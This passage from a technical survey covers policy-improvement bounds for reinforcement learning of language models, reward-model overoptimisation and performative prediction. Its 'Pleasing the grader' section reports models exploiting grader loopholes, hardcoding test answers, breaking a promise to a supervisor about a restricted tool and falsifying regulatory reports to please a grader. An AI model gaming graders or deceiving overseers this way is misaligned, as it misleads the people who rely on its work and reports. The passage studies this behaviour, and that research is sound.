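With τ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, returns range from 0 to 10 and an update can lose up to 1.8 of its gain. With γ = 0.99, returns range from 0 to 100, and τ must be below about 0.00005 to preserve a gain of 1.

Actual losses may be much smaller than the lemma allows for. Suppose that the robot has learned to turn left every time and to be careful, which raises its return from 0.51 to 0.60. The storeroom door then starts to jam with probability τ, and the robot earns nothing when it does. The gain over the original policy becomes 0.09 − 0.54τ, which is positive as long as the door jams less than one time in six. The lemma, applied to this single transition, guarantees a gain only for τ below 0.045.

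The lemma also applies to policies trained in a world model, a learned simulation of the environment. The real environment then counts as the changed one, and τ is the model's largest error. But data from the old policy contain little information about the model's errors in states that the old policy rarely visits. Delgrange and colleagues give an example in which a model predicts a reward of 20 in a region where all real rewards are negative, so the best policy in the model goes straight to that region.

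They limit how much the policy can change, so that knowing the model's average errors on the old policy's data is enough for a guarantee. Each action's probability must rise by a factor of less than 1/γ, which at γ = 0.99 means a rise of about 1 per cent. The guarantee can still be very loose. Suppose that γ is 0.99, episodes last 100 steps, probabilities rise by at most 0.5 per cent, and the model predicts transitions perfectly but is off by 0.001 on the average reward. The bound then allows the real gain to be 30 lower than the gain in the model, although returns can't exceed 63.

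In experiments, the DeepSPI algorithm beat PPO on 41 of 61 Atari environments. It trained the policy on real play and used a model of the game only to shape the network's internal representation. A version that instead trained the policy on play simulated by the model had a lower median score than PPO.

Keeping a new policy close to the old one limits how much the return can fall in any environment, including one that nobody foresaw. If two policies differ by at most D in every state and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their returns differ by at most D/(1 − γ)². With D = 0.001 and γ = 0.9, a single update can lower the return by at most 0.1. But 100 such updates in the wrong direction could lower it by 10, the whole range of possible returns.

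## Do the policy guarantees hold for language models trained by reinforcement learning?

A language model often writes thousands of tokens before it receives a reward, and each token is an action. The trust-region bound weakens as the number of actions grows, so it is weaker for longer responses. Developers also usually train language models without a discount (γ = 1), which makes the factor 1/(1 − γ)² in the bound infinite.

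### A bound for T tokens

A limit on the length of a response, T, can take the place of the discount. The rollout policy is the policy that generated the training samples. Let r₁ be the new policy's probability of the first token divided by the rollout policy's, and so on up to r_T. The true gain is then the average over sampled responses of

reward × (r₁ × r₂ × … × r_T − 1),

and the surrogate gain is the average of

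reward × ((r₁ − 1) + (r₂ − 1) + … + (r_T − 1)).

The reward is multiplied by either the product of the token ratios minus 1, or the sum of each ratio's difference from 1. For two tokens with ratios of 1.1, these factors are 0.21 and 0.20. For 4,096 tokens with ratios of 1.001, they are 59 and 4.1.

Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let D be the largest total variation distance between the two policies' next-token probabilities in any context. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, prove that

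gain ≥ surrogate gain − 2T(T − 1)D².

Each token can add at most D to the surrogate gain, so a response of T tokens can add at most TD. The bound can therefore guarantee an improvement only if D is below 1/(2(T − 1)), which is about 0.00012 for 4,096 tokens.

KL divergence also gives a bound on the penalty. If K is the largest KL divergence in any context, D² is at most K/2, so the penalty is at most T(T − 1)K. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 4,096 tokens and a K of 0.0001. The bound then allows the surrogate gain to be wrong by up to 1,677, although the return can't change by more than 1.

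### Tighter bounds that are still vacuous

The classical bound assumes that the chance that the two policies have written different texts grows in proportion to the number of tokens. Li and colleagues first cap this chance at 1. They also use the fact that KL divergences add up along a response. If each token adds at most K, the total after t tokens is at most tK, so the total variation distance is at most √(tK/2), which grows much more slowly than t. If the policies differ in only a few contexts, the divergence between whole responses is smaller still, and a third type of bound uses that divergence directly.

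| Bound | Information used | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | K = 0.0001 | 1,677 |
| Capped | K = 0.0001 | 114 |
| Square-root | K = 0.0001 | 35 |
| Mixed, KL | Also a KL divergence of 0.01 between whole responses | 8.2 |
| Mixed, total variation | D = 0.005, and a distance of 0.05 between whole responses | 4.1 |

The best value is about 400 times smaller than the classical one, but still larger than the whole range of possible returns. The assumptions in the last row also imply the much stronger bound that the return can't change by more than 0.05 if the distance between whole responses is 0.05.

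The square-root bound, (4/3)T^(3/2)K, falls below 1 only when K is below about 2.9 × 10⁻⁶. If the divergence between whole responses shrinks in proportion to K, the mixed KL bound falls below 1 when K is below about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. Even a bound below 1 may not guarantee an improvement, because the surrogate gain has to exceed the bound on the error. For a surrogate gain of 0.01, the square-root bound requires K to be below 3 × 10⁻⁸.

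Qi and colleagues offer another bound for long responses. Let S be the average total variation distance per token, summed over the response. For rewards between −1 and 1, they prove that

gain ≥ surrogate gain − 4S.

But the surrogate gain can't exceed 2S, so the penalty is always at least twice as large. The bound is valid, but it can never guarantee that the return improves, and it is never stronger than the simple fact that the return can't fall by more than 2S.

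### Two versions of the same model

The surrogate argument requires the surrogate and the objective to agree at the current model. Large training systems effectively have two current models, because one program generates responses quickly and another computes the gradients. The two programs can give the same token different probabilities even when their weights are identical.

Rounding is one cause. Computers round after each addition, so the result depends on the order of the additions. The two programs add in different orders and sometimes use different precision. The effect can be large in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many subnetworks, because a tiny rounding difference can change which subnetworks process the token. Li and colleagues describe a token with a probability of 0.9 in one program and about 0.001 in the other.

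Stale data widen the gap. Responses take time to generate, and the model's weights may change before the trainer uses those responses. A batch can also mix responses from several versions of the model. If two of those versions are 0.3 apart in some context, no new policy can be within 0.1 of both.

*VeXact* is software that generates responses with exactly the same token probabilities as the training program, so researchers can measure the effect of the rounding differences alone. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) used it to train Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, on mathematics problems. The training method was REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method that makes one update per batch, so stale data did not affect the results.

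With ordinary generation software, the model improved at first but got worse after step 280. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the training reward reached 0.753 and the competition score reached 0.534. The runs differed only in their generation software, so the results are strong evidence that the mismatch alone can ruin a training run.

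The average mismatch per token was small, but in a smaller model the log-probabilities of some tokens differed by nearly 1, a factor of about 2.7. Even before training changes any weights, a difference this large on a token with a probability of 0.3 would make the KL divergence in that context at least 0.13, about 46,000 times the three-millionths limit.

### What PPO's clipping limits

Most reinforcement learning of language models uses PPO or a variant such as GRPO, which computes a response's advantage by comparing its reward with the average for several responses to the same prompt. As a safeguard, PPO clips the probability ratio of each sampled token. The total variation distance between the new policy and the rollout policy is half the average of |ratio − 1| over tokens drawn from the rollout policy, so PPO in effect estimates this average from a single sample.

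Qi and colleagues show how badly this can go wrong with two tokens:

| | Rare token | Common token |
|---|---|---|
| Old probability | 0.0001 | 0.99 |
| New probability | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| Ratio | 100 | 0.81 |
| Outside a clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2? | Yes | No |
| Probability moved | 0.0099 | 0.19 |

Clipping stops the first change long before it gets this far, but allows the second, which moves 19 times as much probability. This happens often in language models, because their vocabularies contain many thousands of tokens, most of them rare in any given context. In a training run with a 4-billion-parameter model, the tokens that PPO clipped most often included numbers, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait" and "Since", which matter for reasoning. In another experiment, removing the clipping for tokens with probabilities below 0.1 sped up learning considerably.

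PPO can also leave very large ratios unclipped, because it clips a high ratio only if the advantage is positive. Suppose the generation program gives a token a probability of 0.001, the training program gives it 0.9, and the advantage is negative because the response is wrong. The ratio is 900, and PPO multiplies the token's gradient by the full 900.

Qi and colleagues propose divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO), which limits the change in probability instead of the ratio. In its simplest form, it blocks an update if the sampled token's probability has already moved by more than about 0.15 in the direction the advantage favours. This change is never larger than the total variation distance but can be smaller, so the method can miss shifts among tokens that were not sampled. A version that also tracked the 20 most probable tokens performed about equally well.

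### A test on solvable problems

To compare methods, Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve at least sometimes. A stable method should therefore approach 100 per cent accuracy on them. They used a low-precision number format to expose numerical problems, so the test is harsher than some real training runs.

| Method | Limit on the policy's change | Result |
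|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient with ratios | None | Collapsed |
| CISPO | Ratios capped at 3, but no updates blocked | Collapsed sooner |
| MiniRL | PPO clipping, measured from recomputed probabilities | Collapsed |
| MiniRL with capped ratios | The same, with ratios capped at 3 | Collapsed sooner |
| DPPO | Divergence from the rollout policy | Nearly perfect |
| DPPO, altered | Divergence from recomputed probabilities | Collapsed |

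The step size in such training is often around 0.000001, but the first two rows show that small steps alone don't keep training stable.

"Recomputed" means that the training program calculates the old probabilities again instead of using the ones the tokens were generated with, as many training systems do. The last two rows show that this choice alone can make a stable method collapse. The bound supports the same conclusion, because its penalty depends on the distance from the policy that generated the data. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.9 when it was generated, but the training program recomputes it as 0.5. Clipping at a ratio of 0.8 then lets the probability fall to 0.4, which is 0.5 below the original value.

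Measuring from the right policy isn't always enough. The VeXact study also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with GRPO. With zero mismatch, the training reward stayed at around 0.93. With ordinary generation software and recomputed probabilities, the reward fell to about 0.40, partly recovered and then collapsed to nearly zero. With the original probabilities, the reward still fell to about 0.4 but avoided the final collapse.

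They suggest that the gradient improves the training program's version of the model, which isn't the version that generates the responses. In the first ten steps of a separate test, 17.3 per cent of token probabilities moved in the wrong direction given their advantages, compared with none when VeXact was used.

Qi and colleagues also looked for the updates that cause training to collapse. They started from the unlimited policy gradient and blocked only updates on below-average responses where the sampled token's probability had already fallen by more than 0.5. This kept training stable, even though these updates never made up more than 0.5 per cent of the total. Training still collapsed when they blocked the updates only after a fall of 0.8, or measured the fall from recomputed probabilities. Because blocking these few updates changed the outcome, the experiment is much better evidence of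 a cause than a correlation would be.

### Masking responses or single tokens

Li and colleagues' method, Trust Region Masking, leaves a whole response out of the update if the KL divergence at any of its tokens exceeds a threshold. It discards the whole response instead of blocking single tokens because a change at an early token affects the context of every later one. In tests with an 8-billion-parameter model, ordinary PPO clipping made the mismatch grow and scores fall, while masking kept training stable.

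The abstract describes the result as "the first non-vacuous monotonic improvement guarantees for long-horizon LLM-RL". But the theorem requires the divergence to be below the threshold in every context that the model can reach, and the paper acknowledges that the bound doesn't apply otherwise. A single rejected response shows that this condition is false. Masking therefore happens only when the guarantee has already failed, and it doesn't restore the guarantee.

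The paper also gives a bound without this condition. It starts with the gain on accepted responses and subtracts the share of rejected responses and the total variation distance between the two policies' whole responses. For rewards between 0 and 1, the gain can't exceed that distance, so the bound is never positive and can't certify an improvement either.

Masking whole responses also excludes long responses more often than short ones. If each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, about 90 per cent of responses with 1,000 tokens are kept, but only 19 per cent of those with 16,384. Difficult problems often need long responses, so the model may learn less from these problems. Li and colleagues propose averaging over tokens to reduce this bias, but averaging gives a weaker guarantee.

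DPPO avoids the problem because it keeps the rest of the response. But it doesn't block the update with a ratio of 900 described above, because that update moves the probability back towards the rollout policy. Qi and colleagues also capped ratios at 5 in their larger experiments.

Neither team tested the other's method. The closest comparison is in the VeXact study, where the best remedy both capped token ratios and rejected whole responses, and nearly matched training with zero mismatch. Qi and colleagues found that capping ratios made training less stable, but they did not combine it with rejection. Rejection worked better when based only on the mismatch between the two programs than when it also counted the policy's own changes.

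DPPO has the broader experimental support. In five larger settings, all on mathematics and with models of 8 and 30 billion parameters, it learned faster than GRPO and reached higher scores. GRPO collapsed in one setting and CISPO in another. In an experiment with a learned reward, the reward kept rising after step 150 while scores on a separate benchmark fell. Limits on policy change don't address this failure.

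### Other ways to limit the change

*Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) extends the trust-region bound to a large family of divergences. PPO and the total variation form of DPPO are then special cases that limit the same divergence but estimate it differently. The paper's best method multiplies the logarithm of the ratio by the token's old probability. In the two-token example, this gives about 0.0005 for the rare token and 0.21 for the common one, so it corrects the same flaw that DPPO does.

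This method's average score was 50 per cent higher than the standard version's on mathematics and 14 per cent higher on programming. The theorem doesn't explain these gains. It still contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)², which is infinite without a discount, and it limits the true divergence in every state, whereas the algorithm limits an estimate for one token.

Hard clipping can also discard most stale data. *GIPO* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a weight that declines smoothly as the ratio moves away from 1. This made better use of old data in robot and other control tasks, where new data are hard to collect. But the weight depends only on the ratio, so in a language model the rare token with a ratio of 100 would still get almost no weight.

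### Agents in perturbed conditions

Language models increasingly act as agents that call tools or browse websites, and those tools and websites can change after training. By the simulation lemma, if an episode has at most H actions, the reward is between 0 and 1, and the distribution of each action's result changes by at most τ, then the return changes by at most Hτ. With 15 actions and τ = 0.01, an agent loses at most 0.15. The advantage of one policy over another can shrink by up to twice that, 0.30. With 50 actions, this second limit is 1, the full range of the reward, so it gives no useful guarantee. The bound is still much less pessimistic than the one for policy changes, because its errors add up over actions in the environment, which are far fewer than tokens.

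In practice, changes in the environment can substantially reduce a language model's performance. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) tested five models on a grid puzzle in which hazards could spread and the rules could change during play, and the models did clearly worse than under stable conditions. *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) proposes training agents in noisy environments, and notes that earlier work mostly measured robustness instead of training for it. Such training can raise the average return across the disturbances it includes, but may still lower the return for some of them.

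The agent itself can also change between training and deployment. To save computing power, developers often store weights with fewer bits or remove parts of the network. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* that this can greatly harm agents' performance. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to shop on a simulated website, and compared ordinary training with two methods that add noise to the network during training. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three runs.

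| Training | Unchanged model | Weights stored in 6 bits | 20% of the feed-forward channels removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57.0 | 45.2 | 2.3 |
| Equal noise everywhere | 50.6 | 39.8 | 0.3 |
| Less noise in sensitive channels | 60.0 | 55.7 | 12.4 |

Equal noise made the agent worse in all three conditions, so exposure to disturbances isn't enough by itself. The third method protected the agent well against storage in fewer bits, but removing channels still took away most of its ability.

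The algorithm's design comes from an extension of the trust-region bound. An update improves the agent under at least 95 per cent of disturbances if the expected gain, after the usual penalty, is at least 4.4 times the standard deviation of the gain across disturbances. Less noise in sensitive channels reduces this standard deviation. However, the algorithm doesn't check the condition, and it uses the size of the gradient as a stand-in for the expected gain.

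### Guidance without a guarantee

The limits used in successful experiments are far looser than those in the proofs. For responses of 4,096 tokens:

| Method | Limit used in experiments | Limit needed for the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Trust Region Masking | KL divergence of 0.05 | 0.0000029 for a possible error below 1 |
| DPPO | Total variation distance of 0.15 to 0.20 | 0.00012 for any certified gain |

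The first limit is about 17,000 times too large, and the second is more than 1,200 times too large. No realistic adjustment would close these gaps, because the mismatch between the two programs can exceed the required limits before training starts.

The theory has still been useful for designing algorithms. It implies that developers should measure change from the policy that generated the data, and that they should measure how much probability has moved instead of using probability ratios. Experiments support both recommendations, but the theory doesn't establish how much change is safe. Li and colleagues found that a KL threshold of 0.05 worked, but that 0.1 worked only when combined with a limit on the average divergence. These values come from trial and error on particular models and tasks, and may not suit others. Developers therefore need to test a language model on fresh problems to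 find out whether a given update has improved it.

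## Does a higher learned reward mean the intended goal is better served?

The policy guarantees concern the return that the training program computes. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, that return may be close to what developers want. For most other requests, nobody can write down the reward, so developers train a model to supply one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses to a prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to score the preferred response higher. Developers then train the policy to produce responses that raise that score.

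The true reward is how well a response serves the intended goal. This reward can fall even while every update raises the learned reward, because the reward model is reliable only on responses like those it learned from.

### How far the accuracy carries

Let e be a response's learned reward minus its true reward. The reference policy is the one that wrote the responses used to fit the reward model, and ε is the root-mean-square error on its responses, the square root of the average of e². Let w be a response's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. As in importance weighting, the average error under the new policy equals the average of w × e under the reference policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares. Therefore

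average error under new policy ≤ ε × √(average of w²) = ε√(1 + χ²),

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the average of (w − 1)² under the reference policy.

With ε = 0.1, the bound on a policy's average error is 0.2 at a divergence of 3 and 1.0 at a divergence of 99. A policy has a divergence of 3 if it keeps only a quarter of the reference policy's responses and makes each four times as likely. If it keeps only one in 100 and makes each 100 times as likely, the divergence is 99. The average error can equal the bound. For example, if the reward model overrates one response in 100 by 1 and is right about the rest, ε is 0.1, and a policy that writes only the overrated responses has a divergence of 99 and an average error of 1.

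An error that is the same for all responses doesn't affect a comparison between policies, so the bound for gains is slightly tighter:

true gain ≥ learned gain − ε√χ².

A learned gain of 0.5 then guarantees a true gain of at least 0.33 at a divergence of 3, but at a divergence of 99 the true reward could have fallen by as much as 0.49.

The bound weakens quickly as responses get longer, because the average of w² multiplies from token to token. If the average is 1.01 for the next token in every context, the average for a response of 1,000 tokens is about 21,000. With ε = 0.1, the bound on the error is then 14.5, which is useless for rewards between 0 and 1 because the error can't exceed 1 anyway.

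### Low error, high regret

Regret is the best achievable true return minus the policy's true return. A policy that has optimised the learned reward can have high regret even when ε is low. Suppose true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the reward model is right about every response except one with a true reward of 0, which it scores as 2. If the reference policy writes this response once in 10,000 attempts, ε is only 0.02, and a test on 1,000 of the policy's responses has a 90 per cent chance of missing it. A policy that fully maximises the learned reward always writes this response, so its regret is 1 if the best response has a true reward of 1. If the reference policy wrote the bad response less often, ε would be smaller, but the regret would be the same.

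*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking in terms of this gap. They call a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the states and actions that a base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy gives a lower true reward than the base policy did. For example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes under ordinary driving. In their simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and RLHF, the correlation broke down under optimisation and the true reward fell below its starting level.

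They also prove a lower bound on the true gain. If r is the correlation and both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy, the argument above gives

true gain ≥ (learned gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r.

With a correlation of 0.8 and a learned gain of 1, the guaranteed true gain is 0.5 at a divergence of 1, but at a divergence of 3 the bound no longer guarantees any true gain. The divergence has to compare the states the two policies visit and the actions they take there. Comparing only their choices in each state can understate the change, as with the robot in the hallway.

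### KL and chi-squared penalties

RLHF usually subtracts a penalty from the learned reward, proportional to the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. This keeps the policy close to familiar responses, much as a trust region does, except that the centre of the region stays fixed during training.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail completely if reward errors have heavy tails, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. A policy can then reach any learned reward with a KL divergence from the reference policy close to zero and no gain in true reward. Suppose the probability that the reference policy writes a response with an error above t is 1/t³. The table shows two policies that write such responses more often.

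| Error above | Probability, reference policy | Probability, new policy | Rise in learned reward | KL | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.01 | 10 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.00001 | 10 | 0.0003 | 100,000,000 |

The second policy gets the same useless gain for a much smaller KL penalty, while its chi-squared divergence is a thousand times larger.

The result shows that such policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely find others. They also prove that weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit if the true reward has no upper limit, the errors are independent of it, and both have light tails. The open reward models they tested looked light-tailed. They also searched for inputs that one of these models scored extremely highly. A policy that wrote the best of these inputs 1 per cent of the time would produce a KL divergence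 of 13.35 and raise the average score by less than 0.03. However, errors in real reward models are probably not independent of quality, and future rewards may have heavier tails.

Bounded rewards rule out the catastrophic case. If the learned reward's errors vary by at most 1, the gain in learned reward can exceed the gain in true reward by at most the total variation distance, which is at most √(KL/2). This upper limit is 0.1 for a KL divergence of 0.02, but 1 for a divergence of 2.

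The two penalties also affect moderately overrated responses differently. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies each response's probability by a factor proportional to exp(learned reward/β). If β is 0.1, overrating a rare response by 1 makes it about 22,000 times as likely. With a penalty of β/2 times the chi-squared divergence, w rises linearly with the learned reward, so the same mistake adds only 10 to w. However, rare responses that really are excellent also gain probability more slowly.

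*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO uses the logarithm of w, and the paper's method, χPO, uses the sum of w and its logarithm. The amount of data χPO needs to compete with a given policy depends on that policy's average w, which equals 1 + χ², the factor in the error bound. For methods without this kind of caution, the amount typically depends on the worst-covered policy they could choose.

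In every environment Laidlaw and colleagues tested, penalties on the visited states and actions gave a higher true reward than penalties on action probabilities. Chi-squared penalties often gave a higher true reward than KL penalties, and their results depended less on the penalty's strength. The guarantee requires a finite ε, so it doesn't cover errors with tails heavy enough to have infinite variance.

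### The true reward rises, then falls

The classic measurements are from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have been too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters served as the "true" reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the team trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised policies based on GPT-3 against the smaller models. The learned reward kept rising, while the "true" reward rose at first and later fell, a pattern researchers call over-optimisation.

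They compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and with constants α and β fitted for each method, the curves for the true reward were:

| Method | True reward | Peak | KL at which the whole gain is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | d(α − βd) | d = α/(2β) | 4 times the KL at the peak |
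| Reinforcement learning | d(α − β log d) | d = exp(α/β − 1) | About 7.4 times the KL at the peak |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher true rewards. A larger policy reached its peak true reward at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller one. Adding a KL penalty didn't improve the true reward at any given KL divergence, so it had the same effect as stopping early, though they warn that this may depend on their settings.

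If the learned reward were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for it would always raise the true reward on average. If the true reward and the noise had equal variances, half of each gain in learned reward would be a gain in true reward. The fall in true reward therefore requires a different kind of error, such as errors that become larger or more common as the policy moves away from familiar responses.

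DPO and similar methods show the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits their results, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the true reward. A quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the exact formula is uncertain. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no explicit law for its effect. Developers therefore can't use these curves to calculate how many comparisons would make a given amount of optimisation safe.

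### Pleasing the grader

Many language models now learn from automatic graders, such as programs that run tests on code. These graders have loopholes too. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, models trained in four environments with deliberate flaws often learned to exploit the flaws without being told to. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes hardcoding the answers to test cases as routine in current systems.

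A model could find such tricks by trial and error without any notion of a grader. Reward-seeking is a broader tendency in which the model has beliefs about what its grader rewards and acts on them. It is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards the right thing, a model that aims to please the grader behaves identically to one that aims to do the task.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, test whether a model follows the grader or users by changing its beliefs about what each prefers. They train one copy of the model on invented documents, such as news articles and memos, which say that the grader rewards one coding style and users prefer another. A second copy learns the reverse. If both copies use the style they believe the grader rewards, the model is putting the grader's preference ahead of users'. Documents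 about the grader alone would leave the result ambiguous, because the model might infer that users want the same thing. Stating the preferences in the prompt could make the model suspect a test.

To check the method, they trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please.

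They then applied it to checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that the task can't be completed without that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards completing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
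|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In tests of coding style, the model also became more likely on average to side with the grader over the run, although the trend varied between tests. When the documents contrasted two other parties, such as users and the company's leadership, the model's preference between them changed comparatively little. A summary of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports a similar result in a second honesty test, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying regulatory reports.

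This is strong evidence that beliefs about the grader caused the late checkpoint's behaviour, because the two copies differed only in the documents they learned from. The evidence that reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking is weaker, because it comes from a single training run. The checkpoints also lacked the safety training that a released model would have. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, looked for the same effect in checkpoints of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning and didn't find it. Reward-seeking may therefore depend on the model or on the amount and kind of training.

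### Which behaviours training spreads

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) offers a way to predict such differences. In GRPO, each sampled response makes similar responses more likely in proportion to its advantage. A behaviour's log-weight, which determines how likely the behaviour is, therefore changes in each batch by

constant × share of responses that show the behaviour × their average advantage.

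A behaviour that starts in 10 per cent of responses initially spreads 100 times as fast as an equally advantageous one that starts in 0.1 per cent. Across 318 training runs, the report compared gains predicted from the checkpoint before reinforcement learning with the actual gains. Using both a behaviour's initial frequency and its advantage gave better predictions than using frequency alone.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a general framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when training favours reward-seeking. In the model, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and with enough variety it becomes dominant even if it is very rare at the start.

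For example, suppose a trick has an advantage of 0.5 in one environment and none elsewhere, while reward-seeking, or working out what the grader rewards, has an advantage of 0.1 everywhere. If training uses only the first environment, the trick spreads faster. With 100 equally common environments, the trick's average advantage drops to 0.005 while reward-seeking's stays at 0.1, so reward-seeking spreads faster.

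This complicates the usual remedy for goal misgeneralisation, which is to vary the training environments, for example by changing the coin's position in CoinRun. A model that correctly works out what each grader rewards still scores well when the tasks vary, so varying them does not penalise this habit.

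## What happens when a deployed model changes its own data?

A bank that overestimates an applicant's risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank's next training set then seems to confirm the estimate. A prediction can also make itself wrong, as when drivers fill a route that was recommended as fast. Researchers call such predictions performative. A reinforcement learning policy shifts its data by visiting different states, whereas a performative prediction can change the outcome of the same case. The usual response to distribution shift is to retrain on recent data, but deploying each new version shifts the data again.

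Economists studied the problem long before machine learning. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that published economic forecasts necessarily invalidate themselves, according to a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also titled *Performative Prediction*. In the 1950s, Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon showed that a forecast can still come true if the outcome depends continuously on it. If both are on a scale from 0 to 1, the outcome can't be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 1, so the two must be equal at some forecast.

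### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues extended this idea to machine learning in the original *Performative Prediction*. Their distribution map D(θ) gives the distribution of cases that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. If L(θ, D) is the expected loss of θ on a distribution D, the deployed loss is L(θ, D(θ)), the loss on the data that the model itself brings about. A model θ is

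- performatively stable if L(θ, D(θ)) ≤ L(θ′, D(θ)) for every other model θ′;
- performatively optimal if L(θ, D(θ)) ≤ L(θ′, D(θ′)) for every other model θ′.

A developer can check stability by retraining on data collected after deployment. Optimality is much harder to check because it depends on data that would exist only if other models had been deployed.

One of the paper's examples, with numbers and a setting added, shows the difference. A model predicts that students pass a course with probability 0.5 + θ in group A and 0.5 − θ in group B. Their actual probabilities of passing are 0.7 + 0.2θ and 0.3 − 0.2θ, so confident predictions are partly self-fulfilling. The groups are equally large, and the loss is the squared error.

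| Model | Predicted pass rates, A and B | Actual pass rates, A and B | Deployed loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0 | 50% and 50% | 70% and 30% | 0.250 |
| Stable, θ = 0.25 | 75% and 75% less 50 points, or 25% | 75% and 25% | 0.188 |
| Optimal, θ = 0.33 | 83% and 17% | 77% and 23% | 0.183 |

The optimal model's predictions are exaggerated, but its loss is lower because they push the outcomes closer to certainty. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. Here steering lowers the loss by making more students in group B fail, so a school may not want the model with the lowest deployed loss.

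### When retraining converges

Suppose that a developer repeatedly deploys a model, collects the resulting data and fits the next model exactly. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this process converges under conditions on three quantities:

- the sensitivity s: changing the parameters by a distance of 1 moves the data by an average distance of at most s;
- the smoothness β: moving a case by a distance of 1 changes the gradient of its loss by at most β, and so does changing the parameters by 1;
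- the strong convexity m: the loss curves upwards by at least m in every direction.

Retraining converges if ρ = sβ/m is below 1. To see why, take two models θ and θ′, and let G(θ) and G(θ′) be the models that retraining produces from their data. At G(θ), the average gradient on the first model's data is zero. On the second model's data, the gradient at the same point can have a length of at most sβ‖θ − θ′‖. Because the loss curves upwards by at least m, a point with a gradient of that length lies within sβ‖θ − θ′‖/m of the minimum, which is G(θ′). Therefore

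‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ ρ‖θ − θ′‖.

If the minimum lies on the edge of the permitted range, the proof needs a small adjustment. Each round multiplies the distance between any two sequences of models by at most ρ, so all the sequences approach the same stable model. The distance falls to 1 per cent of its initial value within 7 rounds if ρ is 0.5, 44 if it is 0.9 and 459 if it is 0.99.

A developer can also deploy after every gradient step instead of fitting each model exactly. With suitable step sizes, this converges under the same condition on ρ. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey, frequent deployment works particularly well when the model has little effect on the data. When the effect is stronger, taking many steps between deployments converges faster.

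None of the conditions can simply be dropped. Suppose the loss is yθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and deploying θ makes the outcome y equal to sθ, where s is positive. This loss is convex but has no upward curvature. If θ is positive, so is y, and retraining moves θ to −1. The outcome then becomes negative, and retraining moves θ to 1. However small s is, θ keeps alternating between −1 and 1 forever.

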